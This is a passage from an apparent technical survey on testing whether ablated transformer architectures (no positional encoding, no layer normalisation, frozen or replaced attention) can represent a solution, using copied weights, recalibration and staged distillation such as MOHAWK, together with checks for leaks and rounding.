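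The recalibrated model practically matched the full model, with a difference of 0.0005 nats. The paper reports one perplexity per setting and no variation across random seeds, so this difference doesn't show which model is better. The copied and recalibrated weights prove that this NoPE transformer can represent a language model as good as the RoPE model, to within about a thousandth of a nat on the validation text.

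NoPE also trained from scratch, but it reached a worse loss on the same budget. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the tolerance $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the recalibrated model passes and the from-scratch model fails, but both pass with $\delta = 0.1$.

The recalibrated NoPE model also did better on long inputs than the NoPE model trained from scratch. On three tests that required retrieving facts from texts twice as long as those in training, the recalibrated model succeeded in 28.0%, 41.6% and 23.3% of trials, and the from-scratch model in 9.2%, 36.2% and 21.4%. Gelberg and colleagues used a tuned factor to adjust the recalibrated model's attention scores for the longer inputs. They do not mention doing this for the from-scratch model, so the adjustment may explain part of the difference.

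### How much worse NoPE trains from scratch

On small tasks, leaving out positional encodings hardly reduces accuracy at the lengths seen in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. On most of these tasks, the models without positional encodings (NoPE) and the models with them all had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of those lengths.

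In language modelling, the performance penalty varies from study to study. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of code and found no significant differences within the training length. The first row below gives their results for files of 1,250 to 1,500 tokens. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) reports a larger penalty. It compares models that differ only in positional encoding and measures perplexity at positions 2,000 to 4,000.

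| | Parameters | Training length in tokens | Perplexity with encodings | Perplexity of NoPE | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,024 | 2.559 | 2.618 | 0.02 |
| Gelberg and colleagues | 494 million | 1,024 | 21.72 | 23.77 | 0.09 |
| *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* | 1 billion | 4,096 | 17.2–17.5 | 21.0 | 0.18–0.20 |

The studies differ in their data, sequence length and training settings, so the table cannot show which of these causes the variation. A gap measured in one study is therefore a poor substitute for a from-scratch run in another. The optimiser can also matter, as *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) found that removing RoPE changed the MLPs' internal representations differently depending on the optimiser.

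### Matching more than the number of steps

The DroPE comparison matches the number of tokens but not the learning rate. In the main runs, the learning rate rose to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and fell along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero at step 16,000, it was about 4% of its peak by step 14,000. Recalibration started a new schedule with a peak of $10^{-3}$, roughly 80 times the rate at that point. Gelberg and colleagues explain that the higher rate compensates for the short training budget.

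This doesn't weaken the proof of capacity, but it does affect the comparison with NoPE from scratch, which never had a second period of fast learning. Three runs would separate the effects, with the new schedule applied to all of them after step 14,000:

| First 14,000 steps | Last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|
| RoPE | RoPE |
| RoPE | NoPE |
| NoPE | NoPE |

The first and second runs then differ only in whether the model had encodings at the end, and the second and third only in whether it had them during the first 14,000 steps. The experiment includes only the second of these runs, so the gap of 0.09 nats may include some effect of the learning rate.

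### Recalibrating larger pretrained models

The control also works on models someone else trained. Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE from SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, and recalibrated it for 30, 60 or 120 billion tokens. The model regained over 95% of its original performance within the first 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of its original training. They also recalibrated a 1.7-billion-parameter version for 20 billion tokens, 2% of its original training. The table gives the average scores over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

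| | Original, with RoPE | Recalibrated, without RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 60.25 | 60.62 |

These results show that NoPE models of both sizes can represent solutions that do about as well on the benchmarks as the originals. They don't show that removing the encodings improved the models, because the recalibrated ones had also trained on billions of extra tokens. Testing that would require a comparison with a copy of SmolLM that kept RoPE and trained on the same extra text. The results also don't show whether a NoPE model could learn such a solution from scratch, since nobody trained one that way on the full budget of more than 600 billion tokens.

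The largest model in the paper, Llama2-7B, was recalibrated on 20 billion tokens. Its average score on three long-document tests rose from 20.03 to 26.08. These tests measure how well the model reads longer inputs, so they are less direct evidence that it kept its original abilities.

Recalibration can also add a component. For the smaller SmolLM, Gelberg and colleagues added QKNorm, which rescales the queries and keys before attention compares them. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the final loss was 2.496 with QKNorm and 6.334 without it. At $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the model reached 2.530 without QKNorm, so NoPE does not need the extra normalisation, which mainly made the higher learning rate usable. If the ablated model that failed to train has no QKNorm, the run without it is the right control.

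*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a much larger project that used the same procedure. The project trained a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts, a network that contains many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. It grew the model in stages from smaller ones and removed the main rotary encoding during the 9-billion-parameter stage. The loss rose by about 0.12 nats and recovered quickly.

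This run is weak evidence about transformers. Most of the model's layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent mechanism, which processes tokens one after another and so depends on their order even without positional encodings. The experiment also lacked a matched run that kept the encoding and a run trained without it from the start.

Language models usually finish training at a very low learning rate, when the weights can no longer change much. Shravan's report therefore recommends removing the encoding before this phase, while the model can still adapt. Gelberg and colleagues dealt with this problem by raising the learning rate again.

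### Why training from scratch may fall behind

Gelberg and colleagues attribute the gap to the start of training, when a NoPE model is slow to develop attention patterns that depend on position. They measure such a pattern by its positional bias,

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij} = 0,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, $T$ is the length of the input and the numbers $c_{ij}$ describe the pattern of interest. For a head that should attend to the current token, $c_{ij}$ is 1 at $j = i$ and $-1/(i-1)$ at earlier positions. At position 5, uniform attention contributes $0.2 - 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0$, and attention entirely on the current token contributes 1. The gradient of $A^c$ with respect to the query and key matrices shows how readily small changes to them can create the pattern.

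Theorem 3.4 states that this gradient is small in a NoPE transformer with random weights if the vectors entering the first layer are close together. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any of these vectors and the average of the vectors up to some later position. The proof has four steps:

1. Without positional encodings, scores differ only because the vectors differ. All the scores in a row therefore lie within a constant times $\Delta$ of their average.
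2. Changing every score by at most $b$ changes the softmax weights by at most $b$ in total. The weights in row $i$ are therefore close to $1/i$.
3. Nearly uniform averages of similar vectors are again similar, and the rest of the layer can enlarge their differences only by a bounded factor. The spread in the next layer is at most $A_1\Delta + A_2\Delta^2$, for two constants $A_1$ and $A_2$.
4. Repeating this for every layer keeps all the spreads small. The gradient of $A^c$ depends on differences between the vectors, so it is small too.

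RoPE avoids this limit because its rotations make scores depend on distance even when all the vectors are equal. Changing a query's length then immediately changes how much more the head attends to some distances than to others.

The theorem explains less than it appears to, because it assumes that the initial vectors are close together, which is probably false at the start of training. The paper justifies this assumption by noting that token embeddings start out small, but the proof measures the vectors after normalisation has scaled them to length $\sqrt{d}$. Two independent random vectors of that length are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, or 42 for the experiment's width of 896, and ordinary text contains many different tokens. The bound is also loose for deep networks, because its constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

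A second difficulty is that the theorem concerns the gradient of $A^c$, while training follows the gradient of the loss, and the two can differ. Gelberg and colleagues show that a RoPE model given a string of identical tokens has a nonzero gradient for positional bias. They also state that the loss gradients for its query and key matrices can be nonzero, whereas those of a NoPE model are zero. But the value vectors are all equal in this case, so changing the attention weights does not change the output or the loss, and these gradients must be zero with RoPE as well.

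The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Gelberg and colleagues computed the gradients that push attention towards the current token and the previous one in models with random initial weights. Both gradients were much smaller without RoPE, and the difference grew in deeper layers. This supports the idea that useful positional patterns take longer to form without RoPE.

However, a slow start does not seem to explain the whole gap. The model whose encodings were removed after 8,000 steps had plenty of time to form these patterns with RoPE, then another 8,000 steps to adapt. It still ended 0.032 nats behind the full model, about a third of the gap for NoPE trained from scratch. Unless the learning rate explains this, training without encodings is also less efficient later on.

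### Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

Removing layer normalisation shows why the repair may have to be gradual and why the comparison model needs the same extra training. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it from the smallest, 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model, to make the model easier to analyse. The result is also evidence about what the model can represent without layer normalisation.

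Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation $\sigma$. The rest of the operation is linear, so neighbouring weight matrices can absorb it. Heimersheim replaced $\sigma$ with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over 16 sample texts. Dividing by a constant is also linear, so the final network needs no normalisation step.

Making this change everywhere at once destroyed the model. Its loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20 nats, although guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give only 10.8. Changing a few operations at a time worked. The most successful schedule ran as follows:

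1. Train for 200 steps with all normalisation in place.
2. Between steps 200 and 420, fix the normalisation before each MLP, one layer after another.
3. By step 660, fix it for the queries and keys of each layer.
4. By step 1,010, fix it for the values, which were more sensitive.
5. At step 1,040, fix the final normalisation before the output layer.
6. By step 1,160, remove the separate constants used for the first token and for markers between documents, whose vectors have a much larger standard deviation.

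The run lasted 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens. Heimersheim also trained an ordinary GPT-2 for the same number of steps and with the same learning-rate schedule. The first two columns below give cross-entropy in nats on two text collections, and the third gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

| | OpenWebText | The Pile | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
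| Original GPT-2 | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Further training, normalisation kept | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Further training, normalisation removed | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

Removing normalisation raises the loss by 0.034 nats on OpenWebText and 0.050 on The Pile, compared with a model that kept normalisation and was given the same extra training. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 nats corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. The model without normalisation has a loss on OpenWebText 0.095 nats lower than the original model's, but the extra training used text from that dataset.

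The remaining gap in loss to the matched model could reflect slightly lower capacity or an incomplete repair. The five removal schedules ended with losses between 3.000 and 3.130 on OpenWebText, and the schedule that fixed many operations at once had the highest. Because the loss varied more between schedules than the size of the gap, the gap does not establish a limit on what the network can represent.

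The experiment shows that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without normalisation. It does not measure how much normalisation helps training, because it does not include a GPT-2 trained from scratch without it. Step 4 of the procedure would add that comparison.

Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the result to larger models, up to GPT-2 XL. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes the resulting increase in validation loss as small. It also introduces a smoother method, which phases normalisation out by gradually lowering a single setting, shared by all the affected layers, from 1 to 0.

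With this method, GPT-2 models of all four sizes reached losses similar to those of Baroni and colleagues' models while keeping the final normalisation before the output layer. Those weights are evidence about a transformer without internal normalisation, but the claim that the network needs no normalisation at all requires evidence from the versions that also remove the final one.

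## Freezing or distilling attention from a trained model

Copying weights from a trained model can also serve as a control when attention itself is ablated, but what this can prove depends on which part of attention is frozen. A transformer without positional encodings or layer normalisation can still be given all the other weights of the full model, whereas one whose query and key matrices must keep their random values can't be given the trained query and key weights.

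### Three kinds of frozen attention

"Frozen attention" can refer to three different ablations. In the table, the projections are the query and key matrices.

| Frozen part | Does the attention pattern depend on the input? | What proves capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | No | Working weights around those matrices |
| Projections at trained values | Yes | The trained full model itself |
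| Projections at random values (Frozen-QK) | Yes | Working weights around those random projections |

A model with its projections frozen at trained values can still represent the full model's solution, because setting its free weights to the full model's other trained weights reproduces the full model exactly. Copying trained projections into a Frozen-QK model does not show what Frozen-QK can represent, because it overwrites the random matrices that define the ablation.

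Copying everything except the projections usually fails too, because the other weights have adapted to the trained projections. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the random product $B$ turned the query $(1, 0)$ into $(0.6, -0.8)$. Suppose the full model's product is the identity matrix, the correct key is $(5, 0)$ and a wrong key is $(0, -5)$. In the full model, the keys score 5 and 0, so the correct key gets 99% of the attention. With $B$, they score 3 and 4, so the wrong key gets 73%.

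Moving the key vectors repairs this example, but a linear change of coordinates in the residual stream cannot, in general, repair a whole layer. At width 1,024 with four heads, each head's query-key product has rank 256 and therefore 458,752 degrees of freedom, or about 1.8 million for the layer. The change of coordinates has only about 1.0 million, which is generally too few to turn four random products into four trained ones. A Frozen-QK model therefore needs its own solution, with embeddings, value matrices and MLPs that suit its random projections.

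### Replacing attention matrices by their average

An early test of attention matrices fixed for all inputs came from Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* Their method, PAPA, runs a pretrained encoder on a collection of texts and replaces each head's attention matrix by its average,

$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the head's matrix for text $i$ and $|D|$ is the number of texts. No other constant matrix has a smaller mean squared distance from the matrices it replaces.

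Hassid and colleagues applied PAPA to three pretrained encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. They kept the encoders frozen and, for each of six tasks, trained only a classifier that reads the token vectors from every layer. They compared it with a classifier trained on the same encoder with ordinary attention. Replacing all the attention matrices lowered scores by 8% on average. Replacing half of them, chosen by a learned measure of how much each head relies on its input, made little difference. Models with better original scores lost more, which suggests they rely more on input-dependent attention.

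The table gives scores for the smaller RoBERTa. In the last column all attention matrices are zero, so the encoder passes no information between tokens.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Average matrices | Zero matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
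| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The average is 8%, but results vary widely between tasks. For finding names, the constant matrices recover 0.32 of the 0.35 points that attention adds. For inference between sentences, they recover only 0.03 of 0.12. The paper states that no drop exceeded 20%, but the fall from 0.47 to 0.31 is a relative drop of 34%, so the 20% probably refers to absolute points.

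Each score proves that an encoder with those constant matrices can do at least that well, but does not show how much better it could do after recalibration. Hassid and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the best attention-free model. When they trained the constant matrices along with the classifier, the inference score rose from 0.69 to 0.72 and the grammaticality score from 0.31 to 0.34.

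PAPA raised the smaller models' log perplexity by about 1 to 1.5 on masked-word prediction, the task most of these encoders were pretrained on. The log perplexity of ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task, rose by only 0.44, although it started from a much worse score. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the other encoders had become too specialised in masked-word prediction to tolerate the change. Recalibrating them with the constant matrices in place would test this.

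PAPA's results do not carry over to MixiT, because they depend on which constant matrix is used. With a generic matrix whose weights fall with distance, the smaller RoBERTa scored 0.08 on grammaticality and 0.65 on inference. The results also depend on the input format, since about 40% of the average matrices put most of their weight on special marker tokens. Hassid and colleagues moved the separator tokens to fixed positions so that a constant matrix could attend to them.

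### Distillation in stages

If a component's replacement works very differently from the original, recalibration may have too much to repair. Distillation gives the ablated model, now the student, more detailed targets than the next token alone. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, describe a procedure called MOHAWK, which moves from the inside of each layer to the final output:

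1. **Match the attention matrices.** Give each student layer the vector sequence $u$ that the teacher's layer receives, and minimise the distance between the two matrices that mix the positions:

$$\min_\phi \lVert M_T(u) - M_S(u;\phi)\rVert_F.$$

   Here $\phi$ stands for the layer's trainable weights, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

2. **Match the hidden states.** Minimise the distance between the vectors that the two attention blocks produce:

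$$\min_\phi \lVert \text{Attn}_T(u) - \text{Attn}_S(u;\phi)\rVert_2.$$

3. **Match the final predictions.** Copy the teacher's remaining weights, such as the embeddings and MLPs, and train the whole student on

$$-\sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\,\log p_S(v \mid x),$$

   where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$ after text $x$.

4. **Remove the teacher** and test the student alone.

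In stages 1 and 2, every layer receives correct inputs from the teacher, so the layers can train independently. When the student runs alone, each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the one before, so stage 3 trains the layers to work together.

The loss in stage 3 does not fall to zero even for a perfect student. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 0.80 nats, and a student that gives each token equal probability has a loss of 1.10 nats. The difference of 0.30 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is zero when the predictions agree, so it is the better number to report.

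Many later methods skip stage 1 and match attention outputs directly, since a student may have no attention matrix to compare. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) matches them by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors but not their length. A second stage then refines the model and can correct errors of scale. The final stage of *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) combines ordinary next-token training with a KL divergence over only the $k$ most probable tokens, so the experimenter can store the teacher's predictions in advance.

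Step 4 rules out some methods that transfer attention. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) compares Attention Copy, in which an image classifier uses the teacher's attention maps, with Attention Distillation, in which it learns to produce similar maps itself. A student that still needs the teacher's maps gives no evidence of what a model can do without them. The maps also don't always help. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026), teachers from 7 of 11 model families improved the student's accuracy, by up to 13.9 percentage points, while the worst teacher lowered it by 5.1 points.

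### Distilling Phi-1.5 into a model without softmax attention

Bick and colleagues used MOHAWK to replace all 24 attention layers of Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The replacement, a version of Mamba-2, is a state space model, which reads tokens in order and keeps a summary of fixed size. For one input coordinate $x_i$, the summary $h_i$ and the output $y_i$ are

$$h_i = \alpha_i h_{i-1} + b_i x_i, \qquad y_i = c_i^\top h_i.$$

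Writing out the recurrence gives the weight of token $j$ in the output at position $i$:

$$M_{ij} = (c_i^\top b_j)\,\alpha_{j+1}\alpha_{j+2}\cdots\alpha_i.$$

The vector $c_i$ acts like a query and $b_j$ like a key, while the factors $\alpha$ can shrink the weights on older tokens. There is no softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Stage 1 compares this matrix with the teacher's attention.

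The final student, Phi-Mamba, trained on 80 million tokens in stage 1, 160 million in stage 2 and 2.76 billion in stage 3. It averaged 62.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the teacher, which had trained on 150 billion tokens. Phi-Mamba's weights show that a model of this design can average 62.6% without softmax attention. The replacement for attention is trainable and depends on the input, so the result doesn't show whether a model with fixed attention could do the same.

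A Mamba-2 model trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens averaged 59.6%, but its design and training data differed from Phi-Mamba's. A fair test of trainability would require training Phi-Mamba from random weights.

Bick and colleagues also distilled Phi-1.5 into a student with the same architecture. They set the student's attention weights to random values and copied its other weights from Phi-1.5. The table compares this student with Phi-Mamba and with a hybrid that keeps four softmax attention layers. Every run used 5 billion tokens in total.

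| Stages used | Phi-Mamba | Hybrid | Phi-1.5 architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| 3 only | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The last column measures what the distillation procedure itself loses. A student with the teacher's architecture can represent the teacher's solution, yet it reached only 59.9% when trained on predictions alone. With all three stages, it matched the teacher. Phi-Mamba remained 2.2 points behind after the same three stages, which suggests a limit of the architecture but does not prove one, because Phi-Mamba may be harder to distil into. Some of the variation also comes from the procedure, since hybrids that kept one or two softmax layers scored 61.8% and 62.3%, slightly below the student that kept none.

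An experimenter can also freeze the copied weights during distillation. When Bick and colleagues trained only the Mamba-2 parts, Phi-Mamba scored 61.4%, compared with 62.7% when they trained the whole model. The frozen version is easier to interpret because its MLPs, embeddings and output layer are identical to the teacher's.

### When the student falls short

A successful student proves capacity and shows that richer supervision can reach the solution. A student that falls short still gives an upper bound on the lowest loss the ablated model can reach:

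$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \le L(\theta_{\text{student}}).$$

The bound does not show whether better weights exist. Bick and colleagues tried two simpler replacements for attention, using stages 2 and 3 with 1 billion tokens each. One used Toeplitz matrices, whose weights depend only on the distance between two positions. The other used causal low-rank matrices, which correspond to linear attention (attention without softmax). The students averaged 35.0% and 36.4% on five benchmarks where guessing gives 35%, while a Mamba-2 student trained the same way reached 59.2%.

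Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each type of matrix can approximate real attention. They fitted all three types to attention matrices from another language model, Llama 2. On web text, the average distance was about 12.3 for Toeplitz matrices, 0.128 for low-rank matrices and 0.093 for Mamba-2's, the last two at their largest size. The Toeplitz figure suggests that those matrices lack capacity, although it comes from a simple heuristic and not a full search. The low-rank matrices came almost as close as Mamba-2's, so their student may have failed because of the distillation. A close fit does not prove that a student has enough capacity, however, because each fit covers a single text, while a student has to produce suitable matrices for every text from one set of weights.

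Distillation can also do worse than ordinary training. *SilverSpoon-KD* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 with a student that used softmax attention for the latest 64 tokens and linear attention for older ones. All the student's other weights were copied from GPT-2 and frozen. Trained without distillation, the student reached a perplexity of 53.49, compared with 37.37 for GPT-2, a gap of about 0.36 nats. Distillation alone gave worse results. Since the same architecture did better without distillation, the distilled students understate what it can represent.

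Bick and colleagues conclude that "trainability" and "distillability" are distinct properties of a model. Both are probabilities of success under a stated procedure, so a failed distillation, like a failed run from scratch, could mean either that the model cannot represent the solution or that the procedure did not find it.

### Which weights to copy and which outputs to match

A 2026 study of image models separates what copying contributes from what distillation contributes. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, replaced softmax attention in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They tested five replacements with a cost that grows linearly with the number of tokens. The standard form is

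$$\frac{\phi(Q)\big(\phi(K)^\top V\big)}{\phi(Q)\big(\phi(K)^\top \mathbf{1}\big)},$$

where $\phi$ is a simple function such as ReLU and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. They trained each model for 300 or 600 epochs and averaged over three random seeds.

Copying only the trained query, key and value matrices hardly helped, even where their shapes matched. On ImageNet, the ReLU version of the largest model scored 75.6% with copied attention weights and 76.5% with random ones. An initialisation that used no pretrained weights did better than copying. The copied matrices had been trained with softmax, and a different function turns the same queries and keys into a different attention pattern.

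Adding a loss on the attention outputs during training closed most of the gap to the pretrained softmax model on most datasets. Copying the MLPs helped much more than copying the attention weights, and combining copied MLPs with distilled attention matched the softmax model. Students with the same architecture later succeeded, so the weak results with copied attention were due to the starting point.

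Matching attention outputs worked about as well as matching attention matrices when the student's matrix contained ordinary positive weights. It worked better for a replacement that allows negative weights, whose outputs could still match the teacher's. On Flowers, which has few training images, distilling attention alone left a larger gap than on the other datasets, and for one of the five replacements it did worse than copying.

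Some projects distil most layers and restore softmax attention in the rest. *LT2* (2026) distils Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its layers repeatedly, into such a hybrid. The first stage matches attention outputs on 100 million tokens. The second restores six softmax layers and matches the teacher's predictions. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) gives a method for choosing which layers keep softmax attention. A successful hybrid proves only that a model with those softmax layers can represent the solution, so it cannot serve as the control for a model with no softmax attention.

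### Replacing attention by feed-forward networks

Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Attention*, went further and replaced attention with ordinary feed-forward networks with one hidden layer. Their teacher was a small translation transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. They recorded each attention block's inputs and outputs, trained a separate network to reproduce the outputs from the inputs, and put these networks into the transformer in place of the blocks. This corresponds to stage 2 of MOHAWK without a stage 3.

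Each encoder network takes the whole sentence at once, as 50 word vectors of 128 numbers each, and returns 50 new vectors. Shorter sentences need padding, and the model cannot handle sentences of more than 50 words. Each network trained for 20 epochs on about 200,000 sentences, or at most 200 million words in total. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four translation directions.

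| Attention replaced | Smallest networks | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (teacher) | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Encoder self-attention | 21.5 | 28.6 |
| Decoder self-attention | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| All self-attention | 20.2 | 28.0 |
| Cross-attention only | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| All attention | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Self-attention mixes words within one sentence, and cross-attention lets the translation draw on the original sentence. Replacing all self-attention with feed-forward networks lowered the model's score by only 0.7 BLEU points when the networks were largest. This proves that a model without self-attention can translate sentences of up to 50 words almost as well, but the replacement networks are much larger. Each has up to 41 million parameters, while the attention layer it replaces has about 60,000.

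The low cross-attention scores are consistent with both explanations. Bozic and colleagues suggest that the networks were not expressive enough, and making them larger brought no further gain. But the networks were never trained together. In MOHAWK, adding stage 3 to stage 2 raised Phi-Mamba from 53.3% to 62.3%, so end-to-end training might improve the translation model too. The BLEU score of 11.7 is therefore a lower bound on what such a model can reach.

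Bozic and colleagues also conclude that current optimisation methods cannot train these attention-free models from scratch. They report no scores for such runs, so the experiment supports the claim about capacity but not the one about trainability.

### Distilling around random projections

None of these studies distilled a teacher into a Frozen-QK model, and MOHAWK would need changes to do so. In stage 1, each student layer receives the teacher's vectors, and the frozen projections then determine the attention matrix, so stage 1 has nothing to train. Stage 2 can adjust only how the layer uses that matrix. Forcing the student's hidden states to equal the teacher's would be harmful, as the example with the wrong key shows, because the student needs different vectors to get the right attention from its random projections.

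The alternative is to train the whole student at once:

1. Take the random projections from the run that failed, and keep them frozen.
2. Let each layer read the student's own vectors, so that training can change the embeddings and earlier MLPs to suit the projections.
3. Minimise the prediction loss together with a penalty on the attention matrices,

$$-\sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\log p_S(v \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \lVert M_T - M_S\rVert_F^2.$$

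4. Lower $\lambda$ to zero, so that the student can settle on different attention patterns if they suit its projections better.
5. Remove the teacher and test the student.

Random transformers with trained embeddings and Frozen-QK trained from scratch have both succeeded, which gives some reason to expect this to work. For MixiT, the penalty has no effect because the attention matrices never change, so the student can learn only from the prediction loss or a loss on layer outputs.

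A second student with trainable projections, like the copy of Phi-1.5 in MOHAWK, should be distilled the same way. If this student also fails, the distillation method needs to be improved before the experiment can support conclusions about the random projections. If it succeeds and the Frozen-QK student fails, the random projections cause the difference, either because no setting of the other weights works with them or because such a setting is harder to find.

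## Checking that the weights really hold the solution

Weights that solve the task prove capacity only for the network, inputs and number format they were tested with. If any of these differ from those in the failed training run, the weights may be evidence about a different model. The experimenter can rule this out with a few checks, and two further tests help explain why training missed the solution.

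### Comparing the two networks item by item

The first check is whether the proof is about a slightly different architecture from the one trained. The PARITY study by Chiang and Cholak shows why this check is needed. The transformers they trained matched the hand-built one in depth, head count and positional encoding, but other settings differed.

| | Hand-built, perfect accuracy | Hand-built, low cross-entropy at every length | Trained |
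|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Width | 9, or 18 with layer normalisation | 18 | 16 |
| Hidden MLP units needed or available | 3 | 36 | 64 |
| $\epsilon$ in layer normalisation | Any | 0 | 0.00001 |

As published, neither hand-built network shows that the trained networks' architecture can represent the solution. The version with layer normalisation is two coordinates too wide, and the version with low cross-entropy also has an extra layer and a different $\epsilon$.

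The difference in width is easy to remove. Chiang and Cholak doubled the number of coordinates because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, but one extra coordinate that starts at zero is enough. Subtracting the mean leaves the differences between coordinates unchanged. For example, it turns the vector $(5, 1, 0)$, whose mean is 2, into $(3, -1, -2)$. The next weight matrix can then subtract the last entry from the other two, which gives 5 and 1 again. With this change, the construction needs ten coordinates, which fit into a width of 16.

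Layer normalisation also divides the vector at each position by a different number, which changes the attention scores in the second layer. The variant with uniform attention in both layers, described earlier, avoids this because all its scores are zero. However, its six MLP units subtract a constant 1, which would not scale with the divided vector. The sum of the three token coordinates is 1 before the division and scales with the rest of the vector, so it can replace the constant. With this change, the output keeps the correct sign for any $\epsilon$.

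A transformer with the same dimensions as the trained ones can therefore compute PARITY at every length in exact arithmetic, so the trained models' failure to learn the task with perfect accuracy comes from training.

Low cross-entropy is a separate claim. The extra layer is unnecessary, because the second layer's MLP is unused in the construction and can replace it with 32 hidden units. The value of $\epsilon$ does matter. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the trained networks could have represented a confident solution up to any fixed maximum length by using a larger output weight, but the theorem by Kövér and colleagues rules out a solution that is confident at all lengths.

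### Checking that the removed part has not come back

An ablation can be incomplete because the model can still get the removed part's information another way. This happens most easily with positional encodings, since a causal model can recover position from a start token, as shown earlier. In an unmasked transformer, a start token and uniform attention give only $1/n$, which is the same at every position. Yang and colleagues say these are enough to obtain $i/n$ at position $i$, but the model needs another source for $i$.

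Padding can have the same effect as a start token. Suppose three padding tokens precede every input and a causal model attends to them. They make up 3/4 of the visible tokens at the first real position, 3/5 at the second and 3/6 at the third, so the output of a uniform attention head can encode the position.

The data format can also supply the missing information. For example, the proof that an encoder without positional encodings cannot do retrieval assumes that keys and values are separate tokens. If the data contain "A–1" as a single token, the order no longer matters and the encoder can solve the task.

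Simple tests detect most of these leaks:

- For an encoder without positional encodings, shuffle the input. The outputs should come out in the same shuffled order, apart from rounding.
- For a causal model without positional encodings or a start token, enter a string of identical tokens. Every position should give the same output.
- For frozen weights, compare each matrix with the copy saved at the start of the failed run. They should match bit for bit. Setting the gradients to zero is not always enough to freeze a matrix, because weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can still change it.

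The two inputs should also have the same number of tokens. Blank tokens give a transformer extra computation (*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, 2025), so a control that adds them does not show what the model could do without them.

Some of the computation may happen outside the model, in the program that prepares its weights or positional encoding. The pause-token paper limits this by requiring that one machine can write the weights for length $n$ and another can compute the positional encoding, each with memory that grows only with $\log n$. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses a similar definition, also with separate machines for the model and the encoding.

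These limits exclude encodings that contain answers to unsolvable problems, but they still allow answers to easy ones. For instance, a machine with logarithmic memory can test whether $n$ is prime. If the task is to report whether the input's length is prime, the encoding can contain the answer and the transformer only has to copy it.

A control for one failed run can follow a stricter rule and use exactly that run's positional encoding. Chiang and Cholak did this, using the unusual encoding $i/n$ in both the hand-built and trained networks. Their comparison is therefore fair, but it gives little evidence about models with ordinary encodings.

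### Running the weights in the real number format

A construction that works in exact arithmetic can fail once the computer rounds its numbers. The PARITY network stores the count of 1s as $k/n$, so neighbouring counts are $1/n$ apart. When the spacing between representable numbers is larger than that, some counts round to the same value.

The output is even more sensitive to rounding. With $c = 1$ and even $n$, the probability of an odd count differs from ½ by only about $0.38/n^2$. If the program rounds this probability to ½ before the comparison with ½, a correct "odd" becomes a tie, which counts as "even".

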